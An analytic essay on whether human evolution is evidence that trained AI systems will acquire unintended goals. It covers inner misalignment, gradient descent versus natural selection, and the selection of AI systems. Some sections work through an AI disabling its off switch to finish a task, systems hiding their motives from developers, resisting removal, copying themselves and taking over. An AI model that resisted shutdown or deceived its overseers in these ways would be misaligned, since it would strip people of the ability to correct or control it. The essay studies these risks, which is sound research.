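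A more basic objection is that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even when their spread harms everyone and shrinks the population. Bushes that grow trunks shade their neighbours and replace them, but once every plant has a trunk, they all put energy into wood that could have gone into fruit. Suppose that half of a population of 1,000 carries a gene for grabbing more than a fair share of food. Carriers leave 0.95 offspring each and the others, who go short, leave 0.85. The next generation has 475 carriers and 425 others. The gene's share has risen from 50% to about 53% while the population has fallen to 900, and a gene like this can keep spreading until the species is extinct.

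Cannell finds this criterion absurd as a measure of success, because a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would count as perfectly successful if all ten survivors carried it. He also says that selection acts between groups and species as well as within them, and that humanity is doing well by any reasonable measure.

TekhneMakre, a pseudonymous writer who debated him in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), replies that the great majority of the selection that shaped humans took place within the species. If that is right, human population growth is very weak evidence of whether people do what selection favoured. The relevant comparison is between one person's genes and another's, and people's genes cannot all become a larger share of the total, however much the population grows.

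### Measuring by what people want

TekhneMakre judges people by what they are trying to do. Very many people who could raise a child take care to avoid pregnancy when they have sex, and few men are keen to donate sperm. Yudkowsky and Soares add that sperm banks have to pay donors, and that most tyrants never tried to use their power to have thousands of children.

Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, imagines an offer to kill you now and replace you with a being that would use your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. An agent that cared only about genetic fitness would consider this close to the best offer imaginable, but most people would be horrified. Soares also asks whether you would let someone replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that chose safe, fertile places to live by reasoning alone.

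According to a commenter on Soares's essay, the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby reached a similar view in the late 1980s, long before the debate about AI. They argued that animal and human minds do not represent fitness as a goal. Instead, minds contain many separate adaptations, each of which responds to something that correlated with fitness in the past, such as food, mates or kin.

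Cannell replies that this standard is too strict. A Sumerian of 1000 BC who lived for the success of his children and kin came about as close to pursuing fitness as anyone could, given that biologists did not have the concept until 1964. A brain that runs on 20 watts cannot calculate the genetic consequences of every act, so a good design would rely on simpler goals that usually promote fitness. *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers* similarly argues that an agent that pursues a target through rough substitutes can still count as a mediocre optimiser of it.

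That may be the right description of some people. But people give up a substitute goal when they learn that it no longer serves the real one. An investor who follows a rule of thumb because she wants to be rich, for example, will drop the rule once it starts to lose money. People who learn that contraception lowers their fitness do not usually stop using it. So if the second premise is about what people want for its own sake, it is true of most people, and the objection shows only that their wants once served fitness well.

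People limited their families long before modern contraception, so the familiar story that contraception suddenly broke the link between human aims and genetic fitness is too simple. Some foraging societies, in which a mother could not carry two small children on the move, practised infanticide. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 141 births, of which 54 ended in infanticide. Having children has probably always competed with other desires, and having fewer sometimes left more survivors. The mismatch between aims and fitness is therefore old, and modern conditions have mainly made it easier to see.

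### Measuring by distance from the optimum

A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* suggests that people do "way better than chance but way worse than the optimum" at having babies. For most of history women could have five to seven children, according to *The Global Decline in Human Fertility*, but high infant mortality roughly cancelled this out. As societies grew richer, birth rates fell within one or two generations to below the roughly 2.1 children per woman needed to keep a population stable. The world average is still slightly higher than that, at about 2.3, according to a comment on Cannell's essay.

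In a rich country today, nearly all of those five to seven children would survive, so a couple with two children has well under half the number it could probably raise. The gap is far wider for an individual man, since a determined sperm donor can father dozens of children at little cost. A few men have done so, some by committing crimes. Not every man could do this, because men on average cannot father more children than women are willing to bear, but almost nobody seems to be trying.

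The number of children is an imperfect measure of fitness, because parents who have fewer can invest more in each. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* reports that many evolutionary demographers have argued small families may be adaptive for this reason. If two well-educated children eventually left more descendants than five poorer ones, having fewer children would be less of a departure from maximising fitness than it appears. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares this kind of explanation with others, including "adaptive lag", the idea that modern contraception separated sex from reproduction and that selection had not prepared people to choose the best family size. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* reports that behavioural ecologists have mostly assumed people in industrial societies do not maximise their fitness,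 and that this assumption may partly explain why they studied those societies so little.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* raises another doubt about the optimum. A stronger urge to reproduce might have left people with less time for everything else, including the work that led to industry and its population boom. The essay acknowledges that this is speculative, and it seems hard to test. It also concerns the desires that would have been best in the past. Someone today who wanted above all to spread their genes could do much better at it than most people do.

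The future of the gap is unclear. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to widen, because people have so far accepted every technology that gave them more of what they like but reduced their fitness. Others expect selection to close it, since people who want large families will leave more descendants. Cannell does not count either forecast as evidence, and he is right that a predicted human extinction cannot show that selection failed. But TekhneMakre is also right that people's intentions are facts about the present, and many people say they do not care how many copies of their genes there will be.

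### Which measure matters for AI

Evolution looks successful if we measure it by the number of people alive. But most people have goals other than genetic fitness, and they achieve far less fitness than they could. The second premise should be judged by what people want, because inner misalignment concerns the agent's own goal.

The danger to humanity also depends on results, and here Cannell's case deserves more weight. Agents with the wrong goals can serve the original criterion very well for a long time. People invented farming and medicine because they wanted food and health, and the number of copies of human genes rose enormously. TekhneMakre answers that this was a side effect, because technology gives people power to get what they want, and for a while this also meant more children. An AI system with goals of its own might likewise make its owners rich for as long as that was useful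 to it, so a good record in that period would be weak evidence about how it would behave later.

Cannell's optimism also depends on there being many agents. He argues that individual oddities average out in a large population, so the population as a whole can serve a goal that few of its members pursue consistently. He grants that this averaging would fail if a single AI system took over the world, which he compares to giving one medieval person magical powers. He estimates a 50% to 90% chance that the world resulting from that would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness, and acknowledges that this would leave a high probability of disaster.

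Some critics object that evolution has no goals, so nobody can betray them. TekhneMakre came to agree during the debate with Cannell, and now says that a process selected for one thing and produced an agent that pursues another. Soares also grants the point but does not find it reassuring, since an AI system might not care what its makers had wanted. The point applies equally to AI training, because gradient descent has no goals either. Developers do have goals, though, and they can check whether a system shares them.

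### The weak conclusion and the strong one

The human case supports the modest conclusion that an agent's goals can differ from the criterion that selected it. Many critics accept this, and even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* does not dispute it. Hubinger and colleagues needed nothing more from the example. It refutes the view that a system's goal must be whatever its training rewarded.

The modest conclusion includes no probability or estimate of how large the difference will be. Most people love their children and many want more of them, so selection did instil something close to what it favoured. Soares therefore separates the claim that people are not fitness maximisers, which he hopes is uncontroversial, from the claim that an AI system which cared about goodness only as much as we care about fitness would produce a bad future. He bases the second claim on the argument that small differences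 between goals grow when a powerful agent pursues them to extremes. The history of human birth rates can illustrate this argument about powerful agents but cannot establish it.

The claim that a trained AI system will *probably* have the wrong goal needs the third premise. Suppose that such a mismatch occurs in either 90% or 10% of the agents that processes like selection and training produce, and that we start by thinking the two rates equally likely. If humans are a fair sample of those agents, this one case raises the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 90%. But this applies to AI only if natural selection and gradient descent are similar enough for the rate in one to be evidence about the rate in the other. Otherwise, the human case barely changes the odds for AI.

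## How far natural selection resembles the training of a neural network

Natural selection and gradient descent are both optimisation processes that work without foresight. This resemblance is undisputed but too general to support a prediction about goals, and the two processes differ in most details.

| | Natural selection | Training a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The genes in a population | The weights of one network |
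| How much it can hold | About 750 megabytes (human genome) | About 810 gigabytes (Llama 3.1 405B) |
| Feedback | How many descendants each organism leaves | The slope of the error for every weight |
| What passes to the next round | Genes and, in humans, some culture | All the weights |
| Who can watch and correct | Nobody | The developers |

The figure for the genome comes from *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Human DNA has about 3 billion bases, each of which is one of four chemical letters. Recording a base takes two bits, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At the usual two bytes each, they take up more than a thousand times as much space. Both figures measure capacity, not useful content, since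 much of the genome is repetitive and engineers can often compress a network's weights with little loss.

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> connections between them. The genome has roughly six bits for every million connections, far too few to specify each one individually.

Selection also works from much cruder feedback than training does. A gazelle that dies young may have had excellent eyesight and a weak immune system, and her death counts against the genes for both. The good genes become more common only over many generations, as they turn up in different combinations. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that each generation of selection could provide a handful of bits of information about our ancestors' brains. For comparison, picking one survivor out of eight provides three bits.

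Gradient descent computes a separate slope for every weight with each batch of examples. Getting the same information by trial and error in a model with 405 billion weights would mean nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the model each time.

Developers can also intervene by choosing the examples and rewards, testing the result and training the model again if they dislike what they see. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that our ancestors never encountered ice cream, so evolution could not select against a craving for it, whereas developers who see a model do something unwanted can train it not to. This advantage is limited to situations that developers can create and faults they notice.

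### The genome objection

The main objection to the evolutionary argument starts from the fact that selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an organism learns during its life (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*). Human genes build a brain that can learn and give it some innate sources of pleasure and pain. The child then picks up a language, skills, loyalties and a sense of right and wrong from experience. Selection can influence these only indirectly, through the genes that affect how the brain grows and learns.

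The closest equivalent to natural selection in AI would be a process that adjusts a network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections), its learning rules and its rewards, then lets each version learn from scratch. For example, engineers might try a million such settings for a chess program and keep the ones whose networks win most often, without ever correcting a weight because of a bad move. It would be unsurprising if the winning networks had odd habits, because the engineers had so little control over what each network learned. Barnett and colleagues conclude that such habits reveal very little about a network whose every weight developers train directly, on data they know.

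Pope makes much the same objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He also rejects the common description of modern people as creatures trained in one environment and then released into another. The brain of someone alive today has been learning from modern life since birth, so that person and a distant ancestor are two learners with different training. Goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, is about a single trained system that meets new situations.

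Pope is right about brains, but the genes that make sugar taste good spread in one environment and now operate in another, so the usual description still fits our innate rewards. How much this matters depends on how many of our aims are innate, and psychologists disagree about that. Hunger and sexual desire depend heavily on genes, while opinions about money or religion depend much more on upbringing.

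*The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that natural selection's task may have been impossible, because perhaps no genome of reasonable size can guarantee that every adult, in any surroundings, will want something as abstract as genetic fitness. If so, selection's failure to find such a genome is not evidence that training will fail at an easier task. The essay accepts that developers would probably fail too if they could set only a network's architecture and learning rules, but nobody builds AI systems that way.

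Carlsmith gives a more specific reason in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. Selection could hardly have made people aim for inclusive genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model learns what honesty and helpfulness mean from human text before developers begin to shape its conduct, so those concepts can become part of its motives.

Carlsmith acknowledges that a system can understand a concept without caring about it. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point by noting that a model can learn to predict what drunk people say without becoming drunk. Carlsmith claims only that early understanding makes the concept more likely to shape the model's motives. That seems reasonable, and it means that one plausible cause of the human mismatch is missing from AI training.

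Yudkowsky and Soares accept that selection had to work through a small genome, but they see this as a reason for pessimism about AI. Our ancestors did better if they seemed trustworthy. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that, with few genes to spare, the simplest way to make a creature that looked like a good friend was to make one that really was. A neural network, by contrast, has room to store enormous numbers of conversational patterns, so gradient descent could produce friendly behaviour without any friendship behind it. They also note that evolution seldom produces creatures like us. Lions, for example, routinely kill other lions' cubs.

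This account of how friendship evolved is a guess, though not an unreasonable one. It also weakens the evolutionary argument, because if natural selection and training differ so much that training would not reproduce human friendliness, it is less clear why training should reproduce the human departure from genetic fitness. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that friendliness needed special conditions and that mismatched goals should be expected by default. But they would then need support for that default from something other than the human case.

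### Why human abilities grew so suddenly

Humans foraged for most of our species' history, then went from the first farms to computers in about ten thousand years with little genetic change. Some writers on AI risk expect a similar "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly spread across many fields and the methods that had constrained its goals stop working.

Pope thinks the human jump had a cause that AI training lacks. Suppose that a brain makes two small updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years. Each brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time that selection takes to make one. In most animals, nearly everything a brain learns is lost when the animal dies, but humans preserve some of it by teaching their children. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned survived, culture would advance roughly 100,000 times faster than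 genes. On this account, individual brains may have improved quite smoothly, and the sudden change came when people began passing on more of what they had learned.

The numbers are rough because an update to a brain and a generation of selection are not equal units of progress. But Pope's argument depends only on the gap between the two being very large, and the gap would remain even if his estimate were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

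AI developers waste far less than evolution does. They put most of their computation into one long training run, in which each step builds on the previous one. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from smaller models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, and Pope doubts that all the tuning together used as much computation as the final run. Researchers have also tried training with an inner and an outer loop, which is closer to evolution. One such method spent 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner loop as on the outer one, far below evolution's factor of a billion. Later work removed nearly all of the inner loop's computation and got about the same performance.

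A small part of the human pattern applies to language models. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the models of 2024 to people with amnesia, who remember their education but not yesterday's conversation. If developers found a good way for models to retain what they work out during use, their abilities might improve quickly, though nothing suggests that models have untapped learning on the scale that culture made available to humans.

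Pope accepts that AI abilities could still grow very fast if AI systems did AI research, which they increasingly do, or gathered their own training data. He expects the change to be less abrupt than the human jump, and thinks researchers can study the risks in advance by experimenting on existing systems. Those predictions might be wrong, but we have to judge them by looking at AI research. If Pope's explanation of the human jump is correct, the jump gives us no separate reason to expect that safe-looking goals will fail all at once.

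### The mathematical resemblance

Some mathematics supports the analogy. In one model, an organism's genome is a list of numbers that can vary continuously. The organism has two offspring, a perfect copy and a slightly different mutant, and the fitter one is more likely to survive and become the next parent.

Suppose that fitness rises by 3 for each unit of trait A and by 1 for each unit of trait B. A mutation is equally likely to raise or lower either trait by 0.1, so the four possible mutations change fitness by +0.3, −0.3, +0.1 and −0.1. If the mutant's chance of beating the unmutated copy is 50% plus half the change in fitness, the chances are 65%, 35%, 55% and 45%. Averaged over the four mutations, trait A rises by 0.0075 per generation and trait B by 0.0025. This 3 to 1 ratio matches the ratio of the slopes, so selection moves the genome, on average, in the direction in which fitness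 rises fastest, even though the mutations are random.

In general, under these conditions,

average change in the genome = a positive number × slope of fitness

which is the same kind of step that gradient descent takes, except that fitness goes up where error goes down. The individual steps are noisy. So are those of stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, which estimates the slope at each step from a small random batch of examples.

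The proof depends on assumptions that nature does not meet exactly:

- Fitness depends on the genome in a fixed way. In reality it changes as rivals, prey and parasites evolve.
- The genome is a fixed number of continuous quantities, whereas DNA consists of separate letters and can grow or shrink.
- Mutations are vanishingly small and equally likely in every direction.
- The population is a single parent and its two offspring, and they never mix genes with anyone else.

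A version of the result also holds for a large population that mixes its genes thoroughly, as long as fitness stays fixed and mutations are tiny. The match with stochastic gradient descent is still loose, because the noise there comes from the choice of examples, while in the model of selection it comes from chance in mutation and survival. The result is also less surprising than it sounds, because if mutations favour no direction, only the slope of fitness could give the average step a direction.

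Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, notes that Russell Lande's equation from the 1970s, which biologists have long used to predict how a population's average traits will change, is already a form of gradient ascent. Grimmer also proves that stochastic gradient descent and several more advanced training methods faithfully simulate the evolution of asexual populations with continuous traits once a programmer adds the right kind of random drift. Adam, a very popular method, also needs a small change to the way it carries momentum from one step to the next.

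Frank went further in 2025 and derived one formula for many kinds of learning, including natural selection, gradient descent and Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. He showed that the change in each is a force towards better performance, rescaled by a factor that depends on the curvature of the landscape, plus a bias and some noise. The formula does unify these processes, but it is too broad to be much evidence about goals. It also applies to a person who revises her beliefs by Bayes's rule, and that is no reason to expect her to end up with aims that no one intended.

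These results describe how a search moves through whatever space it is searching. They don't answer the genome objection, because selection searches possible genomes while training searches possible weights.

One way to answer that objection is to match up the parts differently. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, compares the whole of training to evolution and each session with the finished model to a life. He sees gradient descent as a vastly more efficient way to calculate the change that selection would make on average. But he admits that large language models already have more parameters than human DNA has room for, and that a model at the start of a session is far more capable than a newborn. Training seems to combine the roles of evolution and childhood, which is a reason not to expect its results to closely resemble those of either.

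### What a good score leaves open

A more modest defence of the analogy needs hardly any of this detail. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* says that evolution is not part of the real argument. When an optimiser adjusts something complicated until it scores well, we can't tell from the score how the thing achieves it. Without further study, we therefore can't infer with much confidence how the thing will behave in new situations. Human evolution is one example, perhaps the central one.

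*The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, contains a similar defence. The pessimist grants that gradient descent and natural selection differ, but thinks the differences are irrelevant to the lessons he draws. He keeps returning to human evolution because it is the only case we have of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence.

None of the objections so far defeats the modest argument, largely because its claim is so limited. Hubinger's example of the maze with the red doors makes the same point without any biology. But the example shows only that several goals could produce a good score. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same is true of ordinary human conduct. Someone who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone. Both motives fit the behavior, but we eat the cookies unless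 we have specific evidence of a plot.

We are confident that the colleague has not poisoned the cookies partly because we know a lot about people, including that they rarely poison their coworkers. We know much less about trained models, so the example is no reason to relax about them. But it does show that a sinister explanation needs more support than consistency with the facts. Someone who thinks that training will probably produce the wrong goal has to explain why it would favour that goal over the others that fit.

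### Upbringing and breeding as rival comparisons

Many critics of the evolutionary argument think a person's upbringing is a better match for AI training. In this comparison, the brain's reward circuitry, which makes some experiences pleasant and others painful, corresponds to the training objective, and the values the person acquires correspond to the model's goals. Learning changes the connections in a brain directly, as training changes the weights of a network. Both kinds of learner improve partly by predicting what comes next and partly by repeating what brought reward. People and language models also learn from a great deal of language.

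If this comparison holds, a model will usually not pursue reward for its own sake. Parents find it rewarding to see their children happy, yet few would trade a child's happiness for a drug that produced the same feeling. Their goal differs from the reward, so inner misalignment in the strict sense is normal in people. It often does no harm, and most of us would be alarmed by parents who cared only about the feeling.

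Another prediction is that models will mostly absorb the values they are trained on. Barnett and colleagues give the example of a person who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest. We can be fairly sure this person will agree. The example is reasonable, but moral beliefs do not always control behaviour. Some medieval Christian merchants got around a ban on usury by devising elaborate contracts that earned interest under another name.

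Upbringing also gives some reason for concern. Nobody who knew only the brain's innate rewards could have predicted astrology or the details of fashion. People who dislike their own appetites now take drugs to weaken them. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* (2026) points out that bullying or cheating can feel good. Parents therefore sometimes have to work against the rewards a child's brain supplies.

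Comparing training to upbringing suggests that a model's values will differ from its reward signal but usually resemble its teachers' values, with some bad exceptions. This is much less alarming than what people infer from evolution. The comparison also has more evidence behind it, because we can observe how upbringing turned out for billions of people, whereas our species evolved only once.

But selection shaped human brains for life in groups, so parents who teach kindness start with a child who already has some capacity for sympathy and some wish for approval. A network does not start with these, and perhaps the same lessons would affect it differently. Pope says only that human learning is more informative about AI than evolution is, which he considers an extremely low bar.

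The essay on selective breeding adds a third comparison, between AI developers and breeders. Both can choose what to reward, whereas parents cannot redesign a child's reward circuitry. The essay's main example is the dog. Over some ten thousand years with humans, dogs have come to release the hormone oxytocin strongly when they see human faces, and to have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of stress hormones than wolves. Many breeds rarely attack people unprompted, and the breeds that do were mostly bred for aggression. Breeders achieved this even though, unlike developers using gradient descent, they had to wait for useful variations to arise by chance.

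Dogs are encouraging evidence that a chosen reward can shape temperament, but they have never had much power over us. The essay acknowledges that a superintelligent dog might not be safe, since it could decide that humans are mediocre owners and replace us with creatures that play with dogs all day. The essay also says that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which rarely seems to happen to people. It therefore ends by recommending the study of gradient descent itself over any analogy.

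### How much one analogy can change a belief

An illustrative calculation shows why this dispute matters. Suppose we want to know whether advanced AI systems will have goals that differ from what their developers intended, and our only evidence is that humans do not aim at genetic fitness. Suppose also that we are unsure whether the same mechanism governs both cases.

If it does, let the human outcome have a probability of 0.9 when AI goals diverge and 0.3 when they do not. If the mechanisms are different, the human outcome has nothing to do with AI, so let its probability be 0.6 either way. Writing *s* for the probability that the mechanism is shared, and assuming that *s* is the same whether or not AI goals diverge, we get

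likelihood ratio = [0.9*s* + 0.6(1 − *s*)] ÷ [0.3*s* + 0.6(1 − *s*)]

With a 20% chance of a shared mechanism, the ratio is 0.66 ÷ 0.54, or about 1.2. With an 80% chance, it is 0.84 ÷ 0.36, or about 2.3. Someone who began with a 20% probability that AI goals would diverge should move to about 23% in the first case and 37% in the second. Even certainty that the mechanism is shared would raise the ratio only to 3 and the probability to 43%.

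All these numbers are invented, and a person who thought the human outcome almost impossible unless AI goals diverge would get a larger ratio. The calculation still shows why people who agree about human evolution can disagree sharply about its relevance. It also shows that when *s* is low, details of the human case, such as contraception as an example of failed optimisation, can add little, however vivid they are.

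Defenders can raise *s* by describing the mechanism more generally. For instance, it is nearly certain that a good score does not determine the inner goal in either process. But that fact is almost as compatible with good AI goals as with bad ones, so the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 would no longer be appropriate. If they became 0.65 and 0.55, the ratio would be less than 1.2 even with *s* at 100%. A large ratio requires a mechanism that is specific enough to predict bad goals and is present in both processes. The genome objection makes such a mechanism hard to find, since the obvious specific explanations of the human mismatch, such as the small genome and the missing concept of fitness, do not apply to training.

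### Whether direct evidence makes the analogy obsolete

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that by 2026 the analogy should no longer be part of anyone's estimate. A broad comparison with evolution may have been a reasonable part of a best guess about AI in 2005, but researchers can now train models by many different methods and observe how they act in situations unlike their training. The paper compares this to estimating war casualties. Most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, which is a sensible starting point for a guess about the next war. It would be absurd to estimate the casualties of Russia's war in Ukraine this way, because even poor reports from that war are much better evidence than an average over all wars.

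This is hard to dispute for claims about present models. We can test whether a certain kind of training makes a model honest in unfamiliar conversations, and the human birth rate adds nothing useful to the result. Carlsmith adds that people who rely on such tests and count a chatbot's bad behaviour as evidence that the problem is hard should also count good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easier.

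The best reply is that goal risk mainly concerns future systems in situations that nobody can safely arrange. Developers cannot give a model a real opportunity to take control of a country to see what it does, and a sufficiently capable model might recognise a fake one. Tests of present models are direct evidence only about those models, so forecasters must still extrapolate from them to their successors.

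Predictions about future AI systems should still start with evidence from today's models, because the way developers make future systems will probably have much more in common with how they make today's models than with how people evolved. But no model has yet gone from the limited choices it had in training to the enormous range of choices that technology gave humanity. The human case remains one of the few examples of how goals hold up through a change that large, although it is a weak one.

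## Whether a drive for power comes only from natural selection

People also use human evolution to argue that AI is less dangerous than it looks. Our ancestors competed for food, mates and territory, and we inherited the motives that helped them win. Machines have no such ancestors, so they might become more intelligent than people without wanting to survive or to rule.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that a drive for power comes only from natural selection. They describe intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so the goal has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection, which built an instinct for survival into even the simplest organisms. AI systems did not evolve this way, so in them "intelligence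 and survival are decoupled", and people can give them whatever goals they like.

Zador and LeCun support this with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either. Males and females of the same species are presumably about equally intelligent, so something other than intelligence must explain the difference. Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone.

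Elephants are good evidence that intelligence does not bring a love of dominance. They are much weaker evidence that it does not bring drives to survive and acquire resources, since a female elephant who never fights for rank still runs from fire and looks for water. The claim that intelligence does not supply goals is also close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he uses as a reason for concern. A machine without a survival instinct could still have a goal that nobody intended.

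The absence of natural selection rules out dangerous motives only if nothing else produces them. Critics dispute this premise. They argue that an agent might protect itself simply because it must survive to achieve its goal, and that AI systems may undergo selection of their own.

### Self-protection as a means to a goal

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich quote computer scientist Steve Omohundro's 2008 claim that AI systems "will have a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless their makers explicitly build them otherwise. Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis in a 2012 paper, which lists five means that would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping its current goals, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources. For example, an agent has reason to keep its current goals because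 a later version with different goals would stop pursuing the current ones.

*The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell on survival: "You can’t fetch coffee if you’re dead." Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee. If it keeps running, it succeeds 95% of the time, but there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it sets out at once, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. If it first disables its off switch, the delay lowers its chance of success while running to 93%, but nobody can stop it, so its overall chance is also 93%. A robot with only this goal will therefore disable the switch.

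In general, disabling the switch is worthwhile for such an agent when

success lost by disabling the switch < chance of shutdown × chance of success if left running

Here the loss is 2 percentage points and the right-hand side is 9.5. The rule does not depend on coffee, and the robot does not need a fear of death or ancestors that competed to survive.

The example does assume a lot about the robot. The robot must choose whichever action makes a certain outcome most likely, rather than carry out a fixed routine. It must know that it has an off switch and what the switch does, whereas a chess program doesn't represent the fact that it is running on a computer. It must also be able to disable the switch, and nothing else it cares about can count against doing so.

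Suppose we change the last assumption, so that the robot gives tampering with the switch a penalty equal to 10 percentage points of success. Disabling the switch is then worth only 83%, so the robot leaves it alone. But if the errand becomes ten times as important and the penalty stays the same, the gain from tampering outweighs the penalty again. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) prove a similar result in *Alignment by Socialization* for agents that choose between a task and a rule by giving each a fixed weight. As long as the task has any weight, raising its value enough makes the agent almost certain to break the rule.

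A different goal can remove the problem. If the robot's goal is for its owner to get what he wants, and the owner presses the switch only when he has changed his mind about the coffee, being switched off does not interfere with that goal. Instrumental convergence therefore depends on the goal, and for how many goals power is useful is a separate mathematical question.

The case for acquiring resources is weaker in this example. A second robot, equally reliable and independent of the first, would raise the chance of at least one delivery from 95% to 99.75%. A third would add less than a quarter of a percentage point. If acquiring more robots interferes with anything else the agent cares about, it will soon stop. It would want nearly all the world's resources only if having more always served its goal, or if it had no other concerns to weigh against a tiny improvement. This is one reason to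 accept Thorstad's distinction between finding power useful and pursuing it far enough to disempower humanity.

The coffee example is still a counterexample to the claim that only natural selection can make an agent protect itself. Boudry, a philosopher, also objects that talk of an AI system's "goals" is misleading. If he is right about a particular system, the coffee argument does not apply to it. But he and Simon Friederich, another philosopher, expressly leave instrumental convergence out of their joint paper, so the paper's reassuring conclusions concern only selection.

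### Whether AI systems evolve

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that AI systems are already subject to natural selection. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring inherit the traits responsible. Companies build many different AI systems, base new ones on earlier ones, and drop those that sell badly. Hendrycks expects that competition will make companies and governments hand more decisions to AI systems, and that it will favour systems that are deceptive, seek power and have weak moral constraints.

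A system could benefit from this process without wanting anything. Suppose that 1% of the copies of a program are hard to remove. Each month, operators delete half of the ordinary copies but only a quarter of the hard-to-remove ones, and the remaining copies then copy themselves until the total is back where it started. The ratio of hard-to-remove copies to ordinary ones rises by half every month, and after a year the hard-to-remove copies make up about 57% of the total. Computer viruses can spread in this way, and no one thinks they want to survive.

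Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but point out that dog breeding does too, and it has mostly produced friendly animals. They think Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". The broad meaning includes breeding, while his prediction of selfish machines depends on a narrower one, in which no intelligent being chooses the winners.

Boudry and Friederich compare kinds of evolution along several dimensions, using a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In typical biological evolution, small random changes pass from parents to offspring, but AI developers borrow ideas from competitors, redesign whole systems and have some idea of what a change will do. For Boudry and Friederich, the most important difference is who controls reproduction. They call a population domesticated if people decide which members reproduce, and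 feral if it has escaped that control. By this standard, AI systems were domesticated when Boudry and Friederich wrote. GPT-5, for example, came from developers' decisions, not from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

In the example of the stubborn program, domestication would mean that operators look for copies that resist removal. If they find and destroy 40% of the stubborn copies that survived each month's deletions, 45% of the stubborn copies remain, compared with 50% of the ordinary ones, so the stubborn copies become rarer every month.

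Boudry and Friederich conclude that nobody has made a compelling case that developers and markets will select for selfish, power-hungry AI. But they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could come to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing time over many generations. They also warn that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could deliberately breed lethal machines.

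### How well breeders can select

The optimistic half of that conclusion depends on breeders noticing the traits they want to avoid. Boudry and Friederich use aviation to show that competition can make a technology safer. Passengers want to survive their flights, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt the airline Pan Am. But everyone can see when an aeroplane has crashed, whereas someone buying an AI system may be unable to tell whether it would resist removal in circumstances that have not yet come up.

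Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that engineers understand AI systems less well than aeroplanes, but note that breeders worked for thousands of years without understanding genes. This is a fair reply to the claim that ignorance makes selection blind. Breeding also shows how selection can go wrong, since, as they mention, some potato breeders accidentally produced poisonous varieties.

A sufficiently intelligent system might also learn what its breeders want and hide its real motives. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument risks being circular, because a system must already be selfish to have any motive for deceiving people in order to survive. Circularity is a problem only if the original motive has to come from selection. In the coffee example it comes from an ordinary goal, so an agent that expected its makers to replace it could have a reason to hide that goal. Boudry and Friederich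 do not rule out disasters of this kind, but they count them as Darwinian only if selfishness builds up over generations.

A dispute in 2026 raised many of the same issues. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) treats this as much the same as the distinction between domestic and feral AI, so the two sides mostly disagree about how safe breeding is and how close AI systems are to reproducing outside human control.

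Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeding can fail because people have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, if a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have a 90% chance of missing it. They also cite experiments in which models copied themselves to other machines. They grant that this ability did not evolve, but say that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible.

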